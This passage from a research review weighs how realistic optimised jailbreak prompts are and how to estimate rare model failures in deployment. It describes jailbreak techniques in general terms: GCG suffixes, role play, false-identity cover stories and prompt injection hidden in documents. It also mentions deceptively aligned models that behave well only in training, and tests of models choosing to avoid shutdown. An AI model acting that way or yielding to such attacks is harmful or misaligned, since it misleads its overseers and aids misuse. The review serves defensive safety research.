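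For ordinary use, a jailbreak prompt's perplexity matters less than whether similar prompts also make the model fail. Users could come across a jailbreak by accident if it still works when reworded, but they almost certainly won't if changing a few words stops it from working. Two prompts with the same perplexity can differ completely in this respect.

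## What real users and attackers type, and why the difference matters

The most direct way to learn how often people use machine-made jailbreak prompts would be to examine the traffic of the large chat services, but privacy restrictions prevent outside researchers from doing so (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025, *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*). Researchers have instead studied prompts that people post online, public collections of conversations, a survey and a classroom exercise. AI companies also publish some of the misuse they detect. None of these sources is a random sample of what people type.

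### Prompts that people post

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They classed 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way. Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those did so only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most people sharing jailbreaks are amateurs. But 28 accounts had worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, including one on Discord that refined and shared 36 of them over 250 days.

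The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about 1.5 times as long as the other prompts. Most were close in meaning to innocent prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character in a game or story. GCG prompts are very different, usually consisting of a one-sentence request followed by 20 unrelated tokens.

The hand-written prompts also worked well on the models of the time. Shen and colleagues tested 55 of them on questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's rules prohibited. The average success rate on GPT-3.5 was 68.5%, and five prompts exceeded 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But some of the areas were mild, such as legal and financial advice, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak.

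About 9% of the collected prompts were jailbreaks, but this figure doesn't measure how often people use jailbreaks. Some sources existed only to share jailbreaks, and a posted prompt may have had one user or thousands. The collection also ended only five months after GCG was released, so machine-made prompts had little time to spread.

Piet and colleagues built a later dataset partly from the same jailbreaks. They left out optimised attacks such as GCG because they judged them, without a count, to be less prevalent, costly to deploy and demanding of expertise. That judgment is plausible for 2023, the year the data cover, but it doesn't fit well with their decision to include only general-purpose jailbreaks. They chose those because people can reuse and share them, which makes the effort worthwhile. The same is true of a universal suffix, since one person can run the search and everyone else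 can paste the result.

The dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, so about one prompt in six is a jailbreak. For each day, the researchers drew jailbreaks at random from old copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks, with popular ones more likely to be picked. They took the harmless queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The mix is suitable for training and testing a detector, but it reflects how the researchers built the dataset, so it can't show what share of real messages are jailbreaks.

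### Jailbreaks in conversation logs

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) starts from 2,224,629 conversations in six public collections. Some came from general users and some from groups that like to test a model's limits, such as visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference. The researchers measured the complexity of a sample of 103,981 conversations, using 12 measures that included length, variety of vocabulary and how improbable the text was under a small language model. They compared successful jailbreaks, failed jailbreaks and normal conversations.

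They report the differences as Cliff's delta, which compares randomly chosen members of two groups:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X and Y are the scores of random items from the first and second groups. A delta of 1 means that every item in the first group scores higher than every item in the second, and 0 means that neither group tends to score higher. The mean delta over all 36 comparisons was 0.016. If there are no ties, a delta of that size means that the item from the first group scores higher 50.8% of the time and lower 49.2% of the time.

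Few of the individual differences were large either, which matters because differences in opposite directions can cancel out in a mean. Only three exceeded 0.15, below which Creo and colleagues treat a difference as negligible, and all three were between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. The largest was 0.20, for length, which means a jailbreak was longer than a normal conversation about 60% of the time. Creo and colleagues conclude that people's jailbreak attempts have reached a practical ceiling of complexity, not much above that of ordinary conversation.

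The weak point is the definition of a jailbreak. Creo and colleagues counted any conversation in which an automatic classifier scored the user's text above 0.5 for toxicity, and they counted the jailbreak as successful if the model's reply was toxic too. They chose this definition because intent is hard to measure, but toxicity is a poor proxy for it. The definition may include someone who swears at a chatbot for getting a recipe wrong and miss someone who politely asks for something dangerous and adds an adversarial suffix. Many role-play jailbreaks contain no abusive language either.

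Rare cases also barely change Cliff's delta, however extreme they are. Suppose 1% of the flagged texts ended in an unreadable suffix that made them more improbable than every normal text, and the other 99% were no different from normal texts. The delta for improbability would be 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.01, well within the negligible range. In the full collection, that 1% would be more than a thousand conversations. The result is therefore good evidence that typical toxic messages are not elaborate, but only weak evidence about whether anyone sends optimised strings.

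### A survey and a classroom exercise

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 adults in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a week. The survey ran in June and July 2024. About a quarter of respondents had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had at first refused, and roughly half of those had done so more than once. Those who had tried gave three reasons about equally often: entertainment, exploring the chatbot's limits and looking for specific information. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another felt that the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request.

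This definition of jailbreaking is very broad, since it would count rewording a question after a refusal. Grosse and Ebert suggest that "exploring a new technology" may often be a better description. The survey shows that attempts to get around a refusal are common among ordinary users, but it does not show that many of those users want to do harm.

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) had 48 master's students attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, in two-hour sessions, and collected 1,364 dialogues. The tasks ranged from eliciting biased statements to making the model reveal a secret word. Impersonation and fiction appeared in 696 dialogues (51%), often together with other techniques.

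The students didn't have the time or resources to run an optimiser, so the 51% shows what people do when they have to write the prompts themselves, not that they prefer role play to automated search. They could still use the results of automated search, because the organisers let them paste in triggers that other researchers had already found. These triggers had the highest success rate of any category, working in 12 of 51 dialogues (23.5%), compared with 105 of 696 (15.1%) for impersonation and fiction. With so few attempts using triggers, the gap could easily be due to chance or to differences between tasks.

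The shares in these studies differ widely because the researchers counted different things:

| Study | What they counted | Meaning of "jailbreak" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Accounts that post prompts | Posted a prompt tagged as a jailbreak | 11% |
| Creo and colleagues | Conversations | User's text scored as toxic | 5% |
| Grosse and Ebert | Weekly chatbot users in the UK | Ever tried to get around a refusal | 25% |
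| Piet and colleagues | Prompts in a test set | Human-written, general-purpose jailbreak | 17%, set by design |

### What AI companies report

Companies that run chat services see traffic that researchers can't, but they publish only selected cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those responsible included suspected state-sponsored groups, spyware vendors and criminals running fake dating apps. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new and warns that they are not typical, so readers can't use them to estimate how common any technique is.

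Company reports give some idea of how determined attackers get what they want. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about thirty targets and succeeded against a few. According to Futurism's *You're a Red Teamer, Claude*, the hackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for legitimate security-testing organisations. The students in Italy used the same kind of tactic most often, claiming a false identity in plain language.

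Other attackers may not need a jailbreak. OpenAI describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used ChatGPT to produce pieces of code that were "not inherently malicious". The user probably assembled them into something harmful elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such users typically combine AI with ordinary tools, such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different stages. Jailbreak benchmarks can't measure this kind of misuse, because they consist of requests that a safety-trained model ought to refuse.

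### The case against unrealistic prompts

To predict how much harm a model will do in use, researchers should test it on the kinds of input it will receive. Users almost never send strings from a token search, so the success rate of such strings is a poor guide to that harm. Developers who concentrate on reducing it may neglect more common problems.

The general form of this criticism predates GCG. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that researchers had published many powerful attacks on machine-learning systems, while simple tactics were enough for actual attackers. As a result, people defending real systems had not prioritized the published attacks.

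Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident in which an attacker had used gradients. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify with confidence in July 2022. The pages in a small subset that they studied closely used decades-old tricks. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their own expertise.

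Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the method that achieves their aim with the least money and effort, and that defenders should give priority to the attacks they are most likely to face. Academic papers rarely include the information needed to compare attacks this way. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort. Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because most real attackers are like that.

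"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" acknowledges that the claim in its title can't yet be proved. An incident database records only what somebody noticed and reported, and a victim usually can't tell how an attacker arrived at an input. The paper's phishing data also complicate the claim that strange inputs are unrealistic. Most of the 9,000 phishing pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, although the attackers had apparently needed no gradients to make them. The sample contained only pages that had confused the detector, so odd ones were bound to be common. Even so, it shows that real attackers produce some inputs that are unlike a model's training data.

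Part of the argument applies less well to chat models than to other systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same criticism for network intrusion detectors. Attackers can't see the detector's gradients, outsiders aren't supposed to be able to query it, and changes to network traffic must satisfy many technical constraints. But a public chatbot accepts almost any text from anyone. An attacker can get gradients from an open model and try the resulting prompt on the chatbot, although suffixes often don't transfer between models.

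Attackers can also search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) answers Apruzzese and colleagues by considering an attacker who follows GCG's procedure but picks the changes to test at random. Andriushchenko and colleagues had already used random search successfully on chat models, with a hand-written template. Even if "real attackers don't compute gradients", they may still run automated searches.

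The criticism also applies much more to GCG's suffixes, which hardly anyone would write, than to PAIR's prompts. Most of PAIR's successes on Vicuna came from role play, which human jailbreakers also favour. This is partly because PAIR's instructions suggest role play, but a model that is vulnerable to machine-written role play may well be vulnerable to role play written by people.

### Attackers choose what to send

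Defenders of the research reply that security should not be judged by typical input. An attacker looks for any input that works, however unusual, so a model that one strange prompt can jailbreak is insecure even if no ordinary user would type that prompt.

This is a good reason not to dismiss a working attack just because it looks odd. It shows that an attack is possible, but not that anyone will choose it. The attackers in the cases above had simpler options, and an attacker who can succeed with a cover story has little reason to spend an hour optimising a suffix. The argument is strongest where the simple options have stopped working. If a developer trains a model to resist every common form of role play, the remaining attackers will be those willing to try something else, and past traffic will be a poor guide to what they send.

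There is now evidence that some real attackers run automated searches against defences. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware, and to change and rebuild it until none did. The target was security software rather than a chat model's refusals, and the method resembles PAIR's loop of trial and feedback more than it resembles GCG. But the group did let a machine search for an input that gets through, which many critics thought real attackers wouldn't bother to do.

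### One prompt, many users

The effort of finding a prompt matters less if other people can copy it. Hand-written jailbreaks already spread this way. Shen and colleagues sorted their 1,405 jailbreaks into 131 groups of similar wording. Most groups were small, each with an average of two accounts sharing its prompts over 42 days. The 11 largest groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on and adapt the prompts they find to work, while other prompts soon disappear.

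Commercial services can also do the jailbreaking for their customers. Google reported in February 2026 that some underground services, such as Xanthorox, claim to have their own models but rely on jailbroken commercial ones. Their customers don't need to know how to jailbreak a model, or even that the service uses a jailbreak. If one skilled operator finds a prompt by automated search, many unskilled people can benefit from it. Counting the people who run optimisers would then greatly understate how many use the results.

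Optimised suffixes are harder to reuse than hand-written jailbreaks. A suffix often fails on a different model, and changing a few characters usually breaks it. Hand-written jailbreaks hold up better when reworded. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had success rates below 10%. When they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. OpenAI's safeguard apparently targeted the wording of known jailbreaks without removing the underlying weakness.

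A safeguard that recognises known text should therefore work better against a copied suffix than against a copied story, because users can't easily reword the suffix. Attackers could get around this by making many suffixes, and Liao and Sun found thousands that worked for a single request. But somebody would then have to keep running the search and distributing the results, which would remove some of the advantage of copying.

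Defenders can update their filters as well. Piet and colleagues found that a detector trained on the first month of their data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own predictions kept it accurate, because the popular jailbreaks changed slowly. They also built a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it came with, tries the jailbreak on other harmful requests and checks the replies. The monitor was better at finding new kinds of attack, including machine-made prompts from GCG and AutoDAN, which suggests that a defender who trains only on what people have written so far may miss machine-made prompts.

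### Text that no person checks

A language model also reads web pages, emails and documents that its user didn't write, and attackers can hide prompt injections in them. The hidden text doesn't have to look like a user's message or, if nobody reads it before the model does, like anything a person would write.

The conditions for such attacks were already fairly common in 2024. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 12% of people who used chatbots at work had both given a chatbot material from elsewhere and connected one to another program, such as a calendar or email account. The figure for leisure use was 8%. This wasn't necessarily dangerous, since the material may have been harmless and the software secure. Grosse and Ebert also didn't ask whether people had pasted the outside material into the same chatbot that had access to the program.

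This reply greatly weakens the objection that nobody would type such a string, because the attack doesn't require anyone to. The agent-designed optimisers in *Claudini* worked well for this purpose, though some of their suffixes may be impossible to reproduce as ordinary text. By 2026, Anthropic listed prompt injection among the methods opportunistic hackers use.

But an attacker may still not need an optimised string, since a plain sentence telling the model to ignore its user may work. Optimised strings become useful mainly against models that have learned to ignore such instructions. The attacker also can't see the text that the user and the developer supply, so a suffix optimised for one context may fail in another, although searching over many different contexts could make it more reliable. Filters can also scan the hidden text, even if no person reads it.

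Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues point out in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, while in practice a model is one part of a larger system. A filter or a query limit elsewhere in that system makes an attack harder, but a connection to someone's email account makes a successful attack much more harmful.

### Falling costs and cheaper routes

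Piet and colleagues left out optimised attacks partly because of the cost and expertise they require, but those are the reasons most likely to become outdated. PAIR was already cheap to run in 2023, and by 2026 AI agents could write better attack algorithms than the published ones. Someone who doesn't understand GCG could ask a coding agent to run it.

Misuse reports describe a similar change in hacking generally. Anthropic found individuals sustaining campaigns against several victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk from low-risk users, and that how well they organise AI systems to do the work matters more. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers moving from basic prompting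 to autonomous groups of agents. These reports don't measure how many people generate jailbreaks, but they weaken the case that a lack of expertise will stop people from doing so.

Critics can answer that other methods are getting easier too. Attackers choose among the available methods, so making GCG easier to run changes little if copying a role-play prompt still takes almost no effort. The main alternatives to a sophisticated jailbreak are using an open model, using stolen or resold access to a commercial one, and making a request that looks innocent.

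An open model is the strongest of these alternatives, because anyone who has the weights can train away the refusals, and no company can suspend their account. Open models are good enough for many purposes, such as writing scam messages. They don't help attackers who need something that only the best closed models can do, and those are likely the attackers who worry developers most.

Stealing access to a model solves a different problem from jailbreaking it. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for stolen credentials, and the theft can leave victims with cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands. Thieves use the access to run their own AI work and set up proxy services, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Anthropic describes an attacker who used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

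However, a stolen key normally gives access to the same model, with the same refusals. It also hides the attacker's identity and makes somebody else pay, which makes it easier to use methods that need many attempts, such as Best-of-N. Stolen access may therefore increase the use of automated jailbreaks instead of replacing them. Xanthorox is an example of resold access that depends on jailbreaking.

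Innocent-looking requests are a better substitute, as the malware case shows. They work only if the attacker can split the task into harmless parts and combine the results, but AI may make that easier too. On present evidence, easier alternatives probably explain why optimised strings were rare in 2023. They are a weaker reason to expect the strings to stay rare, because the strings will become more appealing if developers block the alternatives.

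### What public records miss

Defenders of the research also respond to the field studies by arguing that skilled attackers avoid being seen. Shen and colleagues found some evidence of this. Discord users had asked others not to share one group of jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. Those jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach public websites, so a researcher who looked only at Reddit would have missed them for months.

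Optimised prompts could be even harder to find. An attacker can run the whole search privately on an open model and send a chat service only the finished prompt. If it works the first time, the service's logs contain one odd message and no sign of the search. A careful attacker would also avoid a chatbot whose conversations end up in a public dataset. The collections that Creo and colleagues used are therefore much better evidence about curious users than about careful attackers.

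This weakens the claim that attackers don't use optimised strings, but it isn't evidence that they do. Public logs can't rule out attackers who avoid them. The companies are in a better position to check, because they could search their own traffic for unreadable suffixes and publish the number. Even a rough count would be more useful than more speculation. A perplexity filter should find most unmodified GCG prompts, though not fluent ones, and people could then remove the false positives.

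### Deliberate misuse and accidental failure

The realism criticism bears differently on deliberate misuse and on accidental failure, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as one problem.

In deliberate misuse, someone wants the harmful output and will change the prompt until they get it. The risk depends on whether they can find or borrow a prompt that works, whether it is worth the trouble compared with other routes, and whether the output helps them do harm, not on how often other people send such prompts. An optimised suffix is therefore relevant evidence, and realism is mainly a question of how hard the attack is to carry out. An attack that uses an unreadable suffix can be realistic in this sense, but a test that gives the attacker a closed model's weights is not, because real attackers would not normally have them.

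In an accidental failure, a user who isn't trying to break the model asks an ordinary question and gets a false, dangerous or offensive answer. The criticism that generated prompts are unrealistic is much stronger here, because users won't type a 20-token suffix by chance. A developer who made a model immune to such suffixes might not prevent any accidental failures. Tests for these failures need to use prompts like those people send, in roughly the same proportions, and estimate the probability of failure on each.

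Generated strings could still be indirect evidence about accidents if they exploit a weakness that ordinary messages also trigger. This is possible because GCG suffixes and readable jailbreaks have overlapping effects inside the model. But those readable jailbreaks were also meant to get around refusals, so the overlap doesn't show that an innocent question would have the same effect. Automated search can be used to look for such questions directly, as when the investigator model generated a question about matadors and bulls.

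Some cases fall between ordinary use and attack. The novelist in Grosse and Ebert's survey meant to get around a refusal but not to do harm, and a developer might decide that the refusal was the mistake. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a document that an innocent user opens. Realistic data about users can help estimate how often people open such documents. But the attacker chooses the hidden text, so a test that used only natural sentences there could miss important attacks.

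## Estimating how often failures occur in use

An attack such as GCG finds only a prompt that causes a failure, which is not enough to estimate how often users will see that failure.

### Why one bad input reveals little about frequency

Nobody knows how many of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible 20-token suffixes work. Liao and Sun found about 12,000 per request on Llama 2, which is only about one in 10⁸⁶, but the true number could be vastly higher. Even if 10⁸⁰ worked, someone typing 20 tokens at random would hit one only about once in ten billion attempts. A successful search doesn't show which number is closer, because it is designed to find working strings even when they are extremely rare. And because people don't type tokens at random, even the exact share of working strings wouldn't give the failure rate in use.

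That rate depends on two quantities:

failure rate = Σ P(x) · p(x)

Here P(x) is the share of all queries that consist of prompt x, and p(x) is the chance that one sampled reply to x shows the failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call p(x) the elicitation probability. An invented example shows how the two quantities interact over a billion queries:

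| Prompt | Times sent | Elicitation probability | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix, one user | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Same suffix, copied by 1,000 users | 1,000 | 0.9 | 900 |
| Ordinary question | 10 million | 0.00001 | 100 |

The ordinary question causes over a hundred times as many failures in use as the suffix does, unless other people copy the suffix. A jailbreak benchmark would nevertheless report a high success rate for the suffix and almost certainly no failures for the ordinary question.

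A failure can be rare because few prompts cause it, or because a given prompt causes it in only a few of the model's replies. Most estimation methods measure one kind of rarity and hold the other fixed.

### What a clean test can't rule out

Suppose a model fails once in ten million queries. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a failure, but a billion queries from users would produce about 100 failures. Jones and colleagues note that language models already process billions of queries a day.

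A test that finds no failures sets only a weak upper limit on the failure rate. After n random queries without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 queries the limit is 0.3%, which would still allow three million failures in a billion queries. Showing that the rate is below one in ten million would take about 30 million queries without a failure.

Safety training also makes it harder to estimate how often failures occur. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues explain in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that it pushes undesirable replies into the tails of a model's output distribution, where developers may never see them before release but users eventually will. Whether 100 failures in a billion queries matter depends on the harm each one does. A hundred rude replies would be a minor problem, but a single reply that helped someone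 make a dangerous weapon could be very serious.

### Replaying real conversations

The most direct approach is to test a new model on messages that people have already sent. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They took random conversations with an earlier model, cut each off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team measured the same behaviours in real traffic to check the predictions.

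The simulation predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common much better than one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses prompts from real users that had caused misbehaviour before. Among behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard test. Since the test used real prompts, its lower accuracy was due to how OpenAI had selected them. This supports the criticism that success on prompts chosen for their difficulty is a poor guide to how often a behaviour occurs in use.

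The rate estimates were less impressive. They were usually within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but for GPT-5.4 they were no better on average than assuming the rates hadn't changed since the previous model. The largest error was for a behaviour called calculator hacking, which the simulation predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies but which occurred in 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked.

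The method samples both prompts and replies from something close to real use, so it counts failures that only rare prompts cause as well as those that appear in only a small share of replies to the same prompt. But it can't detect very rare failures. The team set the detection threshold for new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003%, or 1 in 33,000, and a failure that occurs once in ten million replies is about 300 times rarer than that. The data also excluded temporary chats, business accounts and use through the API, the interface for other companies' software. A careful attacker could well use one of these.

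OpenAI now uses the method alongside red-teaming and targeted tests, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Outsiders can do something similar with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed prompts from WildChat and got weaker but still informative predictions.

### Rare outputs under a stated distribution

Other researchers try to estimate probabilities that are too small to observe directly. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, began with a very simple case. They specify a distribution D of inputs and ask how often a model M will output a chosen token t:

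probability = Pr(M(x) = t), with x drawn from D

The model uses greedy decoding, so all the rarity is over prompts.

One family of methods uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that causes the rare output more often, then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is now the probability of input x under D, and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution, each success counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

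For example, suppose one prompt in a million mentions lavender, half of those prompts make the model output "purple", and no other prompt does. The true probability of "purple" is 5 in 10 million, so 1,000 samples from D would almost certainly never produce it. A tester could instead draw from a distribution in which half the prompts mention lavender. Of 100 samples, about 25 would produce "purple". Each of those prompts is 500,000 times as common as it is under D, so each "purple" output counts as 1/500,000, or 0.000002. The estimate is 25 × 0.000002 / 100, which equals the true probability of 5 in 10 million.

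The main difficulty is finding a good alternative distribution. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, describes two ways to build one. The simpler way uses gradients to make helpful tokens more common at each position, treating the positions as independent. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, with steps adapted from GCG's token swaps. Unlike GCG, it also accounts for how probable each input is under D, so this kind of search can help estimate a frequency.

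The other family, activation extrapolation, runs the model on random inputs, records its activations and estimates how often they would reach the region that produces the token. It doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. The best version splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 1,000 real activations give a million artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the token.

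A similar calculation could use separate records of temperature and wind to estimate how often a day is both very hot and very windy. If one day in 100 is very hot and one in 100 is very windy, the estimate is one day in 10,000, even if no day on record was both. But the estimate will be too high if hot days tend to be calm.

Wu and Hilton tested the methods on models with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions, such as random Python tokens or random English words. The target tokens had true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and each method could use only about as much computation as 65,000 model runs. Both importance-sampling methods did better than activation extrapolation, which did better than ordinary sampling. The version based on GCG's steps did best on the larger models, where interactions between tokens matter more.

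### An alternative to adversarial training

ARC is interested in activation extrapolation because of a weakness in adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model fail and train it to behave well on them. This training may not correct failures on inputs that the search misses. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and badly once it detects that it is in real use, and it might detect this from a clue that no search would find.

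Importance sampling has the same weakness, because it also has to find failing inputs. ARC notes that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate would amount to adversarial training. With activation extrapolation, developers could in principle train the model to lower the estimated probability of failure without ever finding an input that causes one.

ARC gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But the codes behave like random numbers, so it is easy to estimate that any particular code has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

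The case for activation extrapolation is still mostly theoretical, since importance sampling performed better in the tests. The experiments were also very different from the real use of a chat model, because the models were tiny, the inputs were strings of unrelated tokens, and the "failure" was a single token that a filter could easily block. ARC presents the experiments as a first step and wants later work to cover longer outputs and more natural inputs.

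Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them. Wu and Hilton had corrected for zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities because the two parts of an activation aren't really independent.

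Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For instance, an event with a probability of one in a million can be the last of six stages, each of which one in ten samples from the previous stage reaches:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

At each stage, the method keeps the activations closest to producing the token and generates new ones near them. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the strongest older method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer mainly worried about missing a catastrophe might therefore prefer activation extrapolation, even though it is less accurate.

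*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies the same staged approach to whole replies. Its method, RareTrap, requires only sending prompts and reading replies, so the researchers could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well as ten open models. They measured how often prompts caused extremely long replies and, on the open models, also repetitive ones. They could estimate some of these probabilities with as few as 200 queries.

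RareTrap also measures rarity over prompts, since the models again used greedy decoding. But it creates its prompts by converting random numbers into tokens with the help of a separate language model, and the estimates changed considerably when the researchers used a different one. Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use, but the results are useful for comparing models on the same artificial inputs.

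### Forecasting from the worst queries in a test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, forecast rare failures in larger models. They start from the elicitation probability of each query in a test, which carries more information than a single reply. Two queries may both get refusals when one has a 1% chance of a harmful reply and the other one in a billion. The team defines three measures of risk for n queries:

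- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model replies once to each query.

The last of these is

aggregate risk = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i. If a million queries each have a one in a million chance of failure, the worst-query risk is only one in a million, but the aggregate risk is about 63%. If one query has a 63% chance and the rest have none, the aggregate risk is the same, but the worst-query risk is now 63%. A developer could fix that second problem by finding and blocking one query, which wouldn't help with the first.

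The forecast relies on a pattern in the most dangerous queries. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries in deployment.

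In practice, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent of the worst elicitation probability by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast continues as follows:

| Number of queries | Worst elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
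| 10,000 | about 0.2% |
| 100,000 | about 1.7% |

In this example, a test of 1,000 queries with one reply each would almost certainly show no failures, but a larger deployment is forecast to include a query that fails about once in 60 attempts.

Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous substances. They drew small test sets from these queries and compared their forecasts with larger sets from the same pool. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 90,000, the forecast was within one order of magnitude of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 1% counts as accurate if the truth is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores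 instead of the ten highest, was worse and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which takes a single run of the model to compute. A model can word the same information in many other ways, so the true chance of a harmful reply may be much higher. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for the keyword anywhere in the text. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the model would fail on the worst query more than half the time.

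The method can also forecast failures that don't involve an attacker. The team generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, to avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the model's highest chance of choosing such an answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. But a model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do in a real task.

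These estimates measure rarity over prompts, using the chance that a reply to each prompt is a failure. They also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which was true by design in the experiments because both came from the same pool. Historical traffic may satisfy this assumption reasonably well for ordinary users, but new features or kinds of customer could change what people ask.

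The assumption is least likely to hold for attackers, who study a model's replies and change their prompts accordingly. In the example above, the worst elicitation probability was forecast to be 1.7% for 100,000 queries. If someone publishes a universal suffix that works half the time, that probability rises to at least 50% as soon as one person uses it. The ten highest scores in the earlier test contained no information about that suffix. Jones and colleagues describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive and leave changes in the distribution to later work.

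They also compare forecasting with optimisers such as GCG. They write that an optimiser can find failures "too rare to ever come up in practice", but can also miss failures if it searches the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. They tested their forecasts on deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would mean extending the line by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

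### Rare replies to the same prompt

The forecasts require an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a very small probability takes many replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show why collecting that many is worthwhile in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak, to five open models. The table compares the share of requests that got a harmful answer in the model's most predictable reply with the share that got at least one in 10,000 sampled replies.

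| Model | Most predictable reply | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
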